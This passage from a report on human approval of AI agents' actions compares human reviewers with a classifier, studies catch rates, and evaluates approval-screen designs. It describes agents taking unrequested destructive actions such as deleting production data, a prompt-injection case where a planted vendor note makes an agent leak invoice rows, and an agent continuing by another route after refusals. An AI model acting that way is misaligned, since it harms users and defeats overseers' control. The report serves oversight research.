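The `prompt.id` links the decision to the message that started the agent's work, so an investigator can trace the action to Dana's request. The `source` field distinguishes a person's answer from a decision made by a rule or by a hook, a program of the company's own that runs before the call. None of the field's six values is specific to the classifier, so an investigator can't tell from this field alone whether a rule or the classifier allowed a call. Anthropic's logs for Cowork, its agent for office work, show whether the user approved an action, the user rejected it, or it started automatically.

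By default, the log leaves out the text of Dana's request and the details of each tool call. A company can include them, but Claude Code shortens any argument longer than 512 characters. If the agent passed all 412 supplier numbers to a database tool as one piece of text, the log might keep only the first seventy or so. A company that needs the full list has to save it elsewhere.

Niemi, writing for the software company Elastic, notes that every event includes the user's email address. If employees sign in through their company's own identity system, the log records that authenticated identity. This shows who signed in but doesn't separately confirm who clicked "approve". The entry also has room for only one user, so Dana appears as both requester and approver, with no separate place for Sam.

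Sometimes the log doesn't identify even one person, as with `svc-automation`. When someone calls on Claude in a shared channel, it works under an identity that belongs to the whole organization, and Anthropic warns against using the log's user fields to work out who asked.

An optional trace, still in beta, records how long each call waited for a permission decision. A company could use it to discover that someone took nine seconds to approve the deletion of 412 suppliers.

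### How users loosen the rules

Many users have set up rules that let agents run commands without asking them. Anthropic reported in August that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created an allow rule for shell commands. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic added that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules for interpreters such as Python, which in practice permit almost anything. It is unclear from the wording whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those with a rule.

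62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Anthropic published these figures to justify its new default, but they are hard to dismiss because they describe what people did with their own settings.

If Dana had a rule allowing every Python command, `retire_suppliers.py` would run in Manual mode without a prompt. She might have written the rule months earlier so the agent would stop asking for permission to run tests. The log would correctly show that her settings allowed the command, but she would not have decided anything about suppliers.

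People are more reluctant to permit some actions than others. In a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 69.2% of software practitioners said they were less likely to let an agent delete files. A broad rule allowing Python removes that distinction, because a Python program can delete files too.

Auto mode adds a check for people who were bypassing permission prompts, but Anthropic concedes that it is arguably a step backward for someone who reads each command carefully. An engineer at the software company Gusto uses auto mode for most work but checks each call by hand when a session touches production infrastructure, according to an interview Vorwerck conducted for Anthropic (*Running auto mode in production*, 2026).

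Later review of the code doesn't always make up for missing approvals. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) examined 230 pull requests by agents that teams had merged into significant public projects in May and early June. It found that 44.3% had no human reviewer. The share was about two thirds for Claude Code and 12.5% for Cursor, another coding agent. The sample is small and excludes private companies' code. Amplifying also counts only reviewers other than the author, so a developer who was the only person to read the agent's changes before merging them wouldn't count.

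Even so, the finding weakens the case for exempting edits to project files from the auto mode classifier's checks. That exemption assumes that someone can review the changes later. When a team merges them without a reviewer, an edit may reach the live product without either the classifier or a second person checking it.

### What to record when no person approved

When a classifier allows an action, no person has approved that action. Dana asked for something, and someone chose to let a classifier make the decisions, but neither of them agreed to this particular deletion. A record that put Dana's name in the approver field would be false. A more accurate one might look like this, with an administrator called Lee:

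```json
{
  "requester": "dana",
  "approver": null,
  "decided_by": {
    "type": "permission classifier",
    "model": "claude-sonnet-5",
    "runtime_version": "2.1.302"
  },
  "policy": {
    "version": 7,
    "set_by": "lee",
    "set_at": "2026-09-02T10:15:00Z"
  },
  "decision": "allowed"
}
```

The classifier's model matters because it changes. In March it was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the current default is Sonnet 5. A company can choose a different model, and Claude Code substitutes another if the default isn't available. The documented way to check which model the classifier used is to start a session with a debug log and search the log. That works for testing a setup, but an investigator can't turn on the log for a session that ended a year ago, so the company has to record the model at the time.

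People at the company can change the classifier's policy on which systems to trust, what to block and what to let through. Vorwerck interviewed an engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, and a manager at Garner Health, who both set up auto mode not to approve messages to other people. If the classifier later let such a message through, an investigator would want to know whether that setting was in force and who had last changed it.

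If a company hasn't changed the default policy, Anthropic wrote all of it, and nobody at the company can accurately be named in `set_by`. This could easily happen unnoticed because auto mode is now the default. The company can fix this by having a named person read and adopt the default policy, then review it again when Anthropic changes the rules or the model.

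## How often human approvers catch harmful actions

When a person approves an action, the company can record a true name in the approver field. How much an investigator can learn from that name depends on how likely the person was to block a harmful request. If Sam approves nearly everything, Sam's approval of the 412 deletions shows little more than that the request went to Sam. The relevant measure is the catch rate, the share of harmful proposed actions that a reviewer blocks.

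### Approval rates and catch rates

Companies more often publish approval rates, which are easy to collect from logs. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. In August, it put the figure at 97% and suggested that many users were clicking through by reflex.

They may well have been, but the approval rate can't prove it, because most requests are harmless and a careful reviewer should approve those. Suppose agents send Sam 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, and Sam approves 970. Sam might have refused all 10 harmful requests and 20 harmless ones. Or Sam might have refused 30 harmless requests and let every harmful one through. The approval rate is 97% in both cases. In general,

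approval rate = 1 − [p × c + (1 − p) × f]

where p is the share of requests that are harmful, c is the catch rate, and f is the share of harmless requests that the reviewer refuses. With p at 1%, a reviewer who went from catching nothing to catching everything would lower the approval rate by a single percentage point. The rise from 93% to 97% is just as hard to interpret. Users may have paid less attention, or agents may have asked about more routine things.

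Anthropic's comparison of plans with individual requests is better evidence. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, against 3% of individual requests, so they do object when they have something substantial to read. The 39% isn't a catch rate either, since users can reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns against reading repeated approval as growing trust, since people may approve out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver.

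Hospitals have had the same problem with human review for decades. Doctors dismiss many of the warnings that prescribing software gives them about possible allergies, interactions and wrong doses. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) found override rates between 49% and 96% in earlier studies. *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014) found that doctors had overridden 52.6% of 157,483 alerts and that about half of those overrides were appropriate.

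Doctors overrode allergy alerts and alerts about patients' kidney function at nearly the same rate (77.4% and 78.0%), but 92% of the allergy overrides were appropriate, compared with 12% of the kidney ones. The override rates alone would not have shown that doctors handled the kidney alerts worse.

To measure a catch rate, researchers need to know which requests were harmful. The simplest way is to plant some.

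### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

For the study behind its August announcement, Anthropic used a research vendor to hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that it was a coding study. They worked in a test environment, approving or refusing Claude Code's requests. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. The dangerous command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

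The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, and the rest of this table follows by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Many companies would like to use people as a backstop for the classifier. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, about 5%. Requiring their approval as well would have raised the share of commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. People who saw only a few requests a day might do better, but the experiment didn't test this.

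The share of dangerous commands that testers blocked also fell as sessions went on, from about 17% early to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue is the natural explanation, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest all along. Anthropic doesn't report how it chose the moment for each swap, so some of the drop could come from differences between people.

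The experiment has other weaknesses. The testers had no code or data of their own at stake, while Sam would have more reason to read a command that deletes Sam's own supplier records. The testers also knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than usual. The low stakes probably mattered more, but that is a guess, not a finding from data.

 One participant in a different study of people overseeing an agent, described below, admitted to putting in less effort because the tasks felt unimportant.

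Each tester saw only one dangerous command. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless requests the testers refused, and a tester who refused everything would have scored 100%. The planted commands were also obvious, and presumably nothing in the testers' instructions called for them. This favors the classifier, which did far worse on the deliberately ambiguous requests that Ji and colleagues used.

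Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify making it the default. The programmer Simon Willison wrote that he thought auto mode was better than constantly asking people, but he pointed to the 11% it missed. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's related claims about attacks that plant instructions in what an agent reads.

For these reasons, 13.6% is a poor estimate of the share of harmful commands Sam would catch at work. The comparison between human approvers and auto mode is more reliable. Auto mode was right in 800 of the 806 disagreements, and low stakes alone seem unlikely to reverse that result for commands this obviously harmful.

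Careful people do catch some harmful actions. Some of the 52 overreaching actions in Anthropic's March test came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action. The set can't show how often employees catch harmful actions, because it leaves out any that they approved and nobody noticed later. Anthropic still says auto mode shouldn't replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

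### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a production database. Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

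These users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, which probably biases the comparison in favor of auto mode. If many users, like the Gusto engineer, check production work by hand, manual sessions will contain more production-level harm even if the people approving actions are good at it, because those sessions are where such harm is possible. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how common serious harm is in ordinary use.

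Reports of failures have a similar gap, because when a prompt works and someone refuses a bad deletion, there is nothing to report. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, so nobody reviewed the action. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information, and some reports had both problems. One prompt showed only `python3 setup.py`, which reveals no more about its effects than Dana's `python3 retire_suppliers.py`. In one condition of Yan's experiment, users had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that ran, but that count also excludes every action they stopped.

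### Confidence without detection

A person who isn't rushing can still miss a problem. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent whose output the researchers controlled. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the automatic checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a hidden defect in the other two. The researchers told participants at the start that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code.

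Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had results. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 solutions that still contained a defect. They remained about as confident in the second round, even after seeing that some of their earlier solutions had failed.

Most of them had tried to check. The researchers traced where each attempt broke down:

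| Stage reached | Tasks out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond the required check | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized what the evidence meant | 30 |
| Fixed the defect | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. The most common failure was checking something that wasn't relevant to the defect. In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should come to zero.

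Sam could fail in the same way. Sam might open the list of 412 suppliers, confirm the count, look up a few names and find no unpaid invoices. These checks would not reveal that some suppliers are paid only in spring. A log would record that Sam spent several minutes on the list, and Sam would sincerely report having checked it.

Participants spent longer on tasks where they dealt with the hidden defect (10.8 minutes on average) than on tasks where they missed it (5.8 minutes), although some of the extra time presumably went on repairs. The share of defects fixed rose with skill, from 16.7% for beginners to 39.1% for intermediate programmers and 57.1% for advanced programmers, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of AI wears down the skills that oversight requires.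 If they are right, an approver's catch rate could fall over the years even if the requests stay the same.

People seemed more alert after a visible failure, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after such a failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is suggestive at best. Overall performance rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, whereas fatigue would be expected to lower it. Participants had seen their results between rounds, and people approving agents' actions rarely get that feedback.

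Participants in these tasks reviewed code rather than approving a single command, and to succeed they had to repair the defect as well as reject it. The defects also varied widely in difficulty, with participants fixing 8% in one task and 75% in another. Human approvers have no general catch rate, because the rate depends on what the harm looks like.

### Persuasive and compromised agents

Reviewers do worse when the deception comes from the agent itself. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 people tasks such as choosing a job candidate, using agents they had secretly compromised. With a static notice about risk, only 8.6% noticed anything wrong. This rose to 20% with a persistent warning and 25% with one that interrupted the work. The researchers used a generous test, counting anyone who later answered "yes" or "unsure" when asked if something had seemed unusual.

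People who had been confident about spotting AI problems did no better than anyone else. Technical professionals did slightly worse than general users in every group, but the groups were too small for the gap to be strong evidence. Participants weren't asked to approve a specific harmful action, so these results aren't catch rates. They are still relevant because approvers who don't notice a problem have no reason to refuse the action.

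Even a thorough review may not be independent. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports a randomized trial in which 50 specialists in causal inference (working out what causes what from data) analyzed a policy with an AI agent. For each of several decisions with two defensible options, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favor. On the analytical decisions, the specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. When asked afterwards to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent.

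Following the agent wasn't an error, since both options were defensible. But the result suggests that written reasons in approval records can be hard to interpret. If Sam writes "no orders in six months, confirmed dormant", that could be Sam's own conclusion or the agent's, and Sam may not know which.

Overseeing an agent can also help people avoid manipulation. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people completed eight web tasks alone and another eight while overseeing Operator, OpenAI's browsing agent. The websites contained dark patterns, designs that manipulate users into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. People avoided more of them when overseeing the agent than when working alone, although doing so narrowed their attention and added to their mental load.

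### Repetition and rarity

Permission prompts show approvers the same kind of message over and over, and the harmful case is rare. Researchers have long studied both conditions.

In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance and colleagues (2018) scanned people's brains over five days as they looked at security warnings. Their brain responses weakened with repetition. In a separate three-week experiment on people's own phones, participants became substantially less likely to heed warnings about the permissions apps requested.

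But people don't ignore every familiar warning, and how often they do varies widely. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, analyzed more than 25 million warnings shown by the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Firefox users clicked through 9.1% of phishing warnings. Chrome users clicked through 70.2% of warnings about a website's security certificate, compared with 33.0% for Firefox users. Some of those certificate warnings were false alarms, so clicking through wasn't always a mistake.

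Research on doctors also complicates the fatigue explanation. Ancker and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System*, studied 112 primary care clinicians. Their likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder in the same patient visit. Yet the researchers found no effect from workload and no sign that clinicians became less responsive to a newly introduced alert over time. So the number of repeated messages may matter more than how busy or tired the person is.

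Rarity alone makes people miss more of what they are looking for. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures, much as airport screeners look for weapons in luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The pictures were no harder, but people had learned to expect nothing and stopped looking sooner.

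Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found that experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. They added known cancer cases to a clinic's normal stream of mammograms, where cancer is rare, and radiologists missed 30% of them. The radiologists missed 12% in a test set where half the cases were cancers.

However, *Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment* (Gur et al., 2003) varied how often chest X-rays showed an abnormality, from 2% to 28%, and found no significant effect on readers' accuracy. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found that most of the extra misses that occur when targets are rare disappeared when people could correct their last answer. Participants had often seen the target but had already pressed the wrong key out of habit. Wolfe's group later found that letting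 people correct mistakes didn't remove the effect in harder searches.

These percentages come from searching pictures, which is a different task from reading shell commands, so they shouldn't be applied to agents. But approvers probably also miss a larger share of harmful actions when those actions are rarer. The approver of an agent that behaves well 999 times in 1,000 gets very little practice at refusing, and the approver's catch rate may fall as the agent improves.

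### Whether a second reviewer helps

The obvious response is to require two approvers. Hospitals do this for risky drugs by having a second nurse check each dose. The second nurse is supposed to work out the answer independently, without seeing the first nurse's.

Human checks can catch errors that researchers plant. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors*, Douglass and colleagues (2018) tested 43 pairs of nurses in a simulated emergency. Most missed a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight, although checking in pairs raised detection from 9% to 33%. For a wrong vial, detection rose from 54% to 100%. The trial was small, and the improvement for the wrong dose could have been due to chance.

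The evidence for double-checking is weaker on real wards. *Associations between Double-Checking and Medication Administration Errors* (Westbrook et al., 2021) is an observational study of 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of these doses, and nurses nearly always did one, but only 36 of the checks were independent. In most, the first nurse had shared the answer with the second, and these checks prevented no more errors than a single nurse did. Errors were less common when nurses double-checked a dose without being required to, perhaps because they chose to do it when they were already paying attention. An older Australian trial by Kruse and colleagues (1992) found fewer errors with two nurses, 2.12 per 1,000 doses compared with 2.98.

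If the head of purchasing opens the deletion request and sees "Approved by Sam", this is the kind of shared check that made no difference on the children's wards. The trail would contain genuine signatures from two people and satisfy a rule that requires both, even if only one of them, or neither, had formed a view.

### Robo-signing

In about half of US states, a lender must go to court to foreclose on a home. Lenders typically supported their cases with affidavits in which a named employee swore to personal knowledge of facts such as how much the borrower owed. After the housing crash, lenders needed enormous numbers of these affidavits.

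Jeffrey Stephan, who ran a document team at GMAC Mortgage, testified in lawsuits in 2009 and 2010 that he signed as many as 10,000 foreclosure documents a month, or about one per minute of working time. He acknowledged that he didn't read everything he was swearing to and didn't sign in front of a notary, although the documents stated that he had. The practice became known as robo-signing and was common across the industry. In February 2012, the five largest mortgage servicers agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states.

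At DocX, a company that prepared mortgage documents, many employees signed as "Linda Green", a real colleague whose name was short and easy to spell. The company's founder, Lorraine Brown, pleaded guilty in 2012 over a scheme that had produced more than a million fraudulently signed documents.

A passkey would have stopped the fake Linda Greens, because each signature would have come from an identifiable person's device. It would not have stopped Stephan, whose signatures were his own. The number of documents he signed and his sworn answers to a lawyer's questions exposed him.

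When federal regulators reviewed about 2,800 foreclosure files at 14 servicers, they found that borrowers in the sample were generally seriously delinquent, though some foreclosures should not have gone ahead. The delinquencies don't excuse the affidavits, because a court relied on each one as evidence that somebody had checked, so that it could catch the exceptions.

### Cigna's claim denials

In March 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, a large US health insurer, often signed off in batches on claim denials that software had selected. The software flagged claims whose test or procedure wasn't on Cigna's list of accepted ones for the patient's diagnosis. According to internal documents that ProPublica obtained, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that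 it took 10 seconds to submit 50 denials without opening the patients' files.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the process used simple sorting software to speed up payment for common, relatively cheap tests, and that it didn't deny anyone care because the review happened after treatment. But patients could still receive a bill, and they could appeal.

Cigna's reply would be a reasonable defense of the list. If a test is never justified for a certain diagnosis, a doctor may have nothing to add by reading each file. In that case the decision came from the list, and an accurate record would name whoever adopted it, as the `set_by` field does for a classifier's policy. A doctor's name on each denial implies that the doctor made a medical judgment about that patient, which isn't possible in 1.2 seconds.

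### What an approver's name is worth as evidence

If, as before, 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful, each request has a 1% chance of being harmful before review. Reviewers who caught 13.6% of harmful requests, like Anthropic's testers, and refused 3% of harmless ones would approve about 9 of the 10 harmful requests and 960 of the 990 harmless ones. A request they approved would still have a 0.9% chance of being harmful. If a reviewer caught 89% of harmful requests and refused 0.4% of harmless ones, that chance would fall to about 0.1%.

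An approval by the first kind of reviewer is therefore good evidence that the company followed its procedure but almost no evidence that the action was safe. Both kinds of reviewer leave the same signature, so a company that wants to rely on its approvals has to find out which kind it has. The most direct way is to plant harmless imitations of dangerous requests, although the results hold only for harms like the ones imitated.

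After the damage, an investigator usually won't have a measured catch rate, but can look at the approver's other decisions. Sam spent nine seconds on 412 suppliers, which is strong evidence against a full review, though Sam's history could strengthen or weaken it. If Sam had approved 60 requests that morning and refused nothing in a year, the approval would look much like one of Stephan's affidavits. If Sam had sent back two earlier lists because they contained seasonal suppliers, the investigator would have reason to think Sam normally read them, and should ask what was different about this one.

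## Designing approval requests that reviewers can judge

A poor approval isn't always the approver's fault. Sam's screen read "Permanently delete 412 suppliers from production", and nothing in that sentence indicated that some of the suppliers were seasonal. Sometimes even a reviewer who reads the whole request carefully will find nothing wrong, because the harm comes from something the agent did earlier.

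### When every part of the request looks harmless

Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". The agent reads a vendor's note in which an attacker has planted instructions, and it copies raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. It then asks permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor.

The file contains exactly the data that the user said must not leave. But a person who checked only that the agent is allowed to send files, that the auditor is an approved recipient, and that the file name is unremarkable would have no reason to refuse. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative authorization failure, in which an action that is permitted on its own completes a workflow the user has forbidden.

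To catch a file transfer that violates the user's original restriction, the approver has to connect that restriction, the source of the file's contents and the proposed recipient. An ordinary approval request shows only the recipient and the file name. Binding the approval to the exact action doesn't prevent the violation, because the file sent is the one the person approved.

### Four screens compared

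Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen called the Cumulative Consent Ledger for this problem and compared it with three simpler screens. They recruited 80 people and assigned 20 to each screen. Each person made 12 decisions about an agent's requests, half of which were harmful. The tasks involved email, cloud documents and purchasing, and some took the agent 12 steps.

| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
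|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Description and exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those, the user's instructions and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Cumulative Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The share of harmful requests they approved was 22.5 percentage points lower when they saw the full log than when they saw the short description.

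The ledger contains the same facts as the log but organizes them around the effect of the pending action, so comparing the two isolates the value of better organization. Reviewers' approval rate for harmful requests was 8.3 percentage points lower with the ledger than with the log. After adjusting for differences such as the type of task, Hossain and colleagues estimate a 7.9-point reduction, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The result favors the ledger, but better organization may have made no difference. Reviewers also took about twice as long with either screen as with the short description, and the extra time matters more the more often an agent asks for approval.

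The ledger did no better than the log on violations that depended on a chain of steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with each screen. A single statement of the effect may be too short to explain how data passed through several files.

The participants were unpaid volunteers from social media, and the researchers call their analysis exploratory because they did not preregister it. The even mix of harmful and harmless requests is a bigger problem for anyone applying the results at work, because it makes needless refusals seem few relative to the harmful requests stopped. If 10 of 1,000 requests were harmful and people behaved as they did in the study, switching from the short description to the ledger would stop about three more harmful requests, but people would also refuse about 58 more harmless ones.

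Reviewers who rarely see a bad request would probably behave differently from those who see them often. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews baggage-screening research in which people who rarely encountered threats missed more of them and raised fewer false alarms.

### Sam's request, redrawn

Suppose the agent chose the 412 suppliers by looking for any with no orders since April 16, and the company pays its seasonal suppliers in March. A screen modeled on the ledger might look like this:

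```
DANA ASKED FOR
  "Retire suppliers we no longer use"

IF YOU APPROVE, THIS WILL RUN
  supplier_db.delete on production, 412 suppliers   [open list]

EFFECT
  The agent chose these suppliers from purchase records
  dated April 16 to October 16 [E07]. The command would
  permanently delete them [E09].

NOT KNOWN
  Whether this would also delete linked contracts

[Refuse]  [Approve]
```

It follows the four principles behind the ledger:

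- Restate the user's intent. The screen quotes Dana word for word, so Sam can see that she wrote "retire" and the agent proposes "delete".
- Bind to the exact action. The tool, the database and the list come from a trusted record, not from the agent.
- Compose the consequence. One statement connects the pending deletion to the earlier step that produced the list. Sam knows about the March payments and could realize that the search had missed them.
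- Keep every claim checkable. Sam can open events E07 and E09 to see the evidence, and the screen admits what the system doesn't know.

Sam still has to judge from the effect statement whether the deletion is a mistake, and may not think of the seasonal suppliers even with the dates in view.

Software has to write the statement without relying on the agent's account. In Hossain and colleagues' system, a monitor records each tool call and tracks which data went into each file. If the agent read five sources before writing a file, the monitor treats the file as possibly containing data from all five. Of 120 harmful test requests, the monitor flagged 107, missed seven, and reported that it had too little evidence to decide on six. It also wrongly flagged five of 120 harmless requests. The volunteers saw only correct statements, so the study didn't test whether people would notice a wrong one.

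The monitor also reduced harm without a human reviewer. When it blocked every action it flagged or couldn't judge, one agent carried out harmful actions in 6 of 120 runs instead of 52, and another in 7 instead of 58. Each agent completed four fewer harmless tasks. Hossain and colleagues suggest letting the software block clear violations and sending people the cases where evidence is missing. This seems a better use of Sam's time than reviewing everything. But the monitor can only enforce written restrictions. If nobody had written a rule about seasonal suppliers, the deletion would violate nothing, and only someone who knew about those suppliers could object.

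### Faster reviews and false confidence

Organizing information better can also make people more confident in wrong answers. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the log of an agent that looks things up on the web, adding a checklist of the task's requirements, a list of the agent's assumptions, and links from both to the evidence. Twelve employees of a large technology company then judged the correctness of the agent's answers, half of which were wrong.

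When people correctly rejected an answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new design and 271 with the old one. Their overall accuracy rose only slightly, from 73% to 77%, or two more correct judgments out of 48. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new design and 3.6 with the old one. These figures are rough because few people took part.

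In the ledger study, by contrast, people's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the ledger than with the log. The difference may come from where the summary came from. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues based their checklist on the agent's own reasoning, so if the agent wrongly concluded that it had met a requirement, the person saw a green check mark. The ledger's statements came from a separate record and were correct. If that explanation is right, a company that lets an agent summarize its own work could make approvers more confident without making them more accurate.

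In an earlier round of the research, people recognized 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's process and 65% when they saw requirements and assumptions, although the tasks weren't evenly balanced between designs. Those who accepted wrong answers often said the process looked reasonable. Sam could easily make the same mistake, because searching for suppliers with no recent orders is a sensible way to find unused ones, and a flowchart of the agent's steps would show nothing odd.

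### What practitioners look at

The October 2026 study *Let the Agent Do It?* drew on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those respondents, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. These answers are self-reported, so the true level of care may be lower.

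About a third of respondents (31.8%) said they check which file a request names, but in the auditor example that file is `report.csv`, which looks fine. Most said they look more closely when an agent asks to write, delete or gain higher privileges (76.6%), or when a request is unexpected (63.6%). Sending an expected file to an expected person would not prompt either check, so the approval screen has to draw attention to the file's origin.

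The study also recommends showing whether people can undo an action. Sam's screen could add a line such as "Recovery: only from last night's backup". Practitioners judged deletions partly by whether they were reversible, since losing a file that Git can restore is much less serious than losing one for good.

Reviewers also need a way to specify what they are refusing. One interviewee refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. The study therefore suggests separate options for refusing one command and for ruling out a whole approach. If Sam refuses only the command to delete 412 suppliers, the agent might try to mark them inactive, which would be welcome, but it might also try to delete them in smaller batches. An option to forbid any deletion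 of suppliers would prevent the smaller deletions, as long as software enforces it. Nobody appears to have tested whether either change improves approvals.

### Making people stop and think

Some of the most encouraging evidence supports asking reviewers to type a reason for each decision, though it comes from a classroom. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) reports a randomized experiment in which 129 students each received eight AI suggestions for revising a proposal they had written, four of them deliberately flawed. Students who had to justify each decision in writing accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% for those who only chose "accept" or "reject". They also accepted 86% of the sound suggestions, compared with 81% for the other group, so they weren't simply rejecting more.

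Many of the reasons people wrote were empty, such as "it's reasonable", and some repeated the AI's own argument. Having to write a reason apparently helped people decide, even though the reasons were poor evidence of how they had decided. The experiment covered only eight decisions, and someone who has to justify 60 approvals a day might soon start pasting the same sentence.

Forced delays have a weaker record. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) cites earlier studies in which well-framed delays reduced people's overreliance on AI advice. But Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, note that people still miss more targets when targets are rare, even when made to wait before answering. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026), people also reported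 more effort and frustration when a timer locked them out of a chatbot than when they used ordinary ChatGPT.

A delay would also make the authorization trail less informative. Sam's nine-second approval is useful evidence that nobody read the whole list. If the "approve" button stayed inactive for a minute, every approval would take at least a minute, even if the reviewer spent that time on something else.

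Another method is to have people commit to a judgment before they see the AI's. The software could ask Sam which kinds of supplier must stay, and only then show the agent's list. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes research in which this kind of method reduced automatic acceptance more reliably than explanations did. It also cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent, and none of the three such methods tested reduced the influence of AI recommendations.

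Alerts seem to help people notice problems much more when claims are easy to check. When Li and colleagues interrupted people with alerts about a compromised agent, the share who noticed a problem rose from 6.3% to 40% on a cover-letter task and from 9.8% to 50% on a search task, where checking was easy. On trip planning, which required more detailed checks, it rose only from 7.9% to 15%. Many people who saw the alerts but missed the problem trusted the agent more afterward, because they took the alerts as a sign that the system was protecting them. An alert that reads "this action may be risky" could therefore do some harm unless it also gives Sam something quick to check.

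The evidence on second reviewers is mixed outside hospitals too. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which having two people search the same images reduced misses of rare targets and another in which it didn't. A company that adds a second approver should at least hide the first approver's answer from the second.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating the people who oversee agents to keep them attentive. They base this on research on automation and do not test it. Rotation could replace Sam with someone who is more alert but doesn't know about the seasonal suppliers. A company could limit this risk by rotating only among people who know the data.

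No published study appears to have tested typed reasons, forced delays, second approvers or reviewer rotation on people approving agents' actions. A company that adopts any of these measures should measure whether it works.

### Planted test requests

Airports measure their screeners' performance with threat image projection, in which software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. The system gives screeners feedback and records the share of inserted threats that each one finds. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports whose share falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

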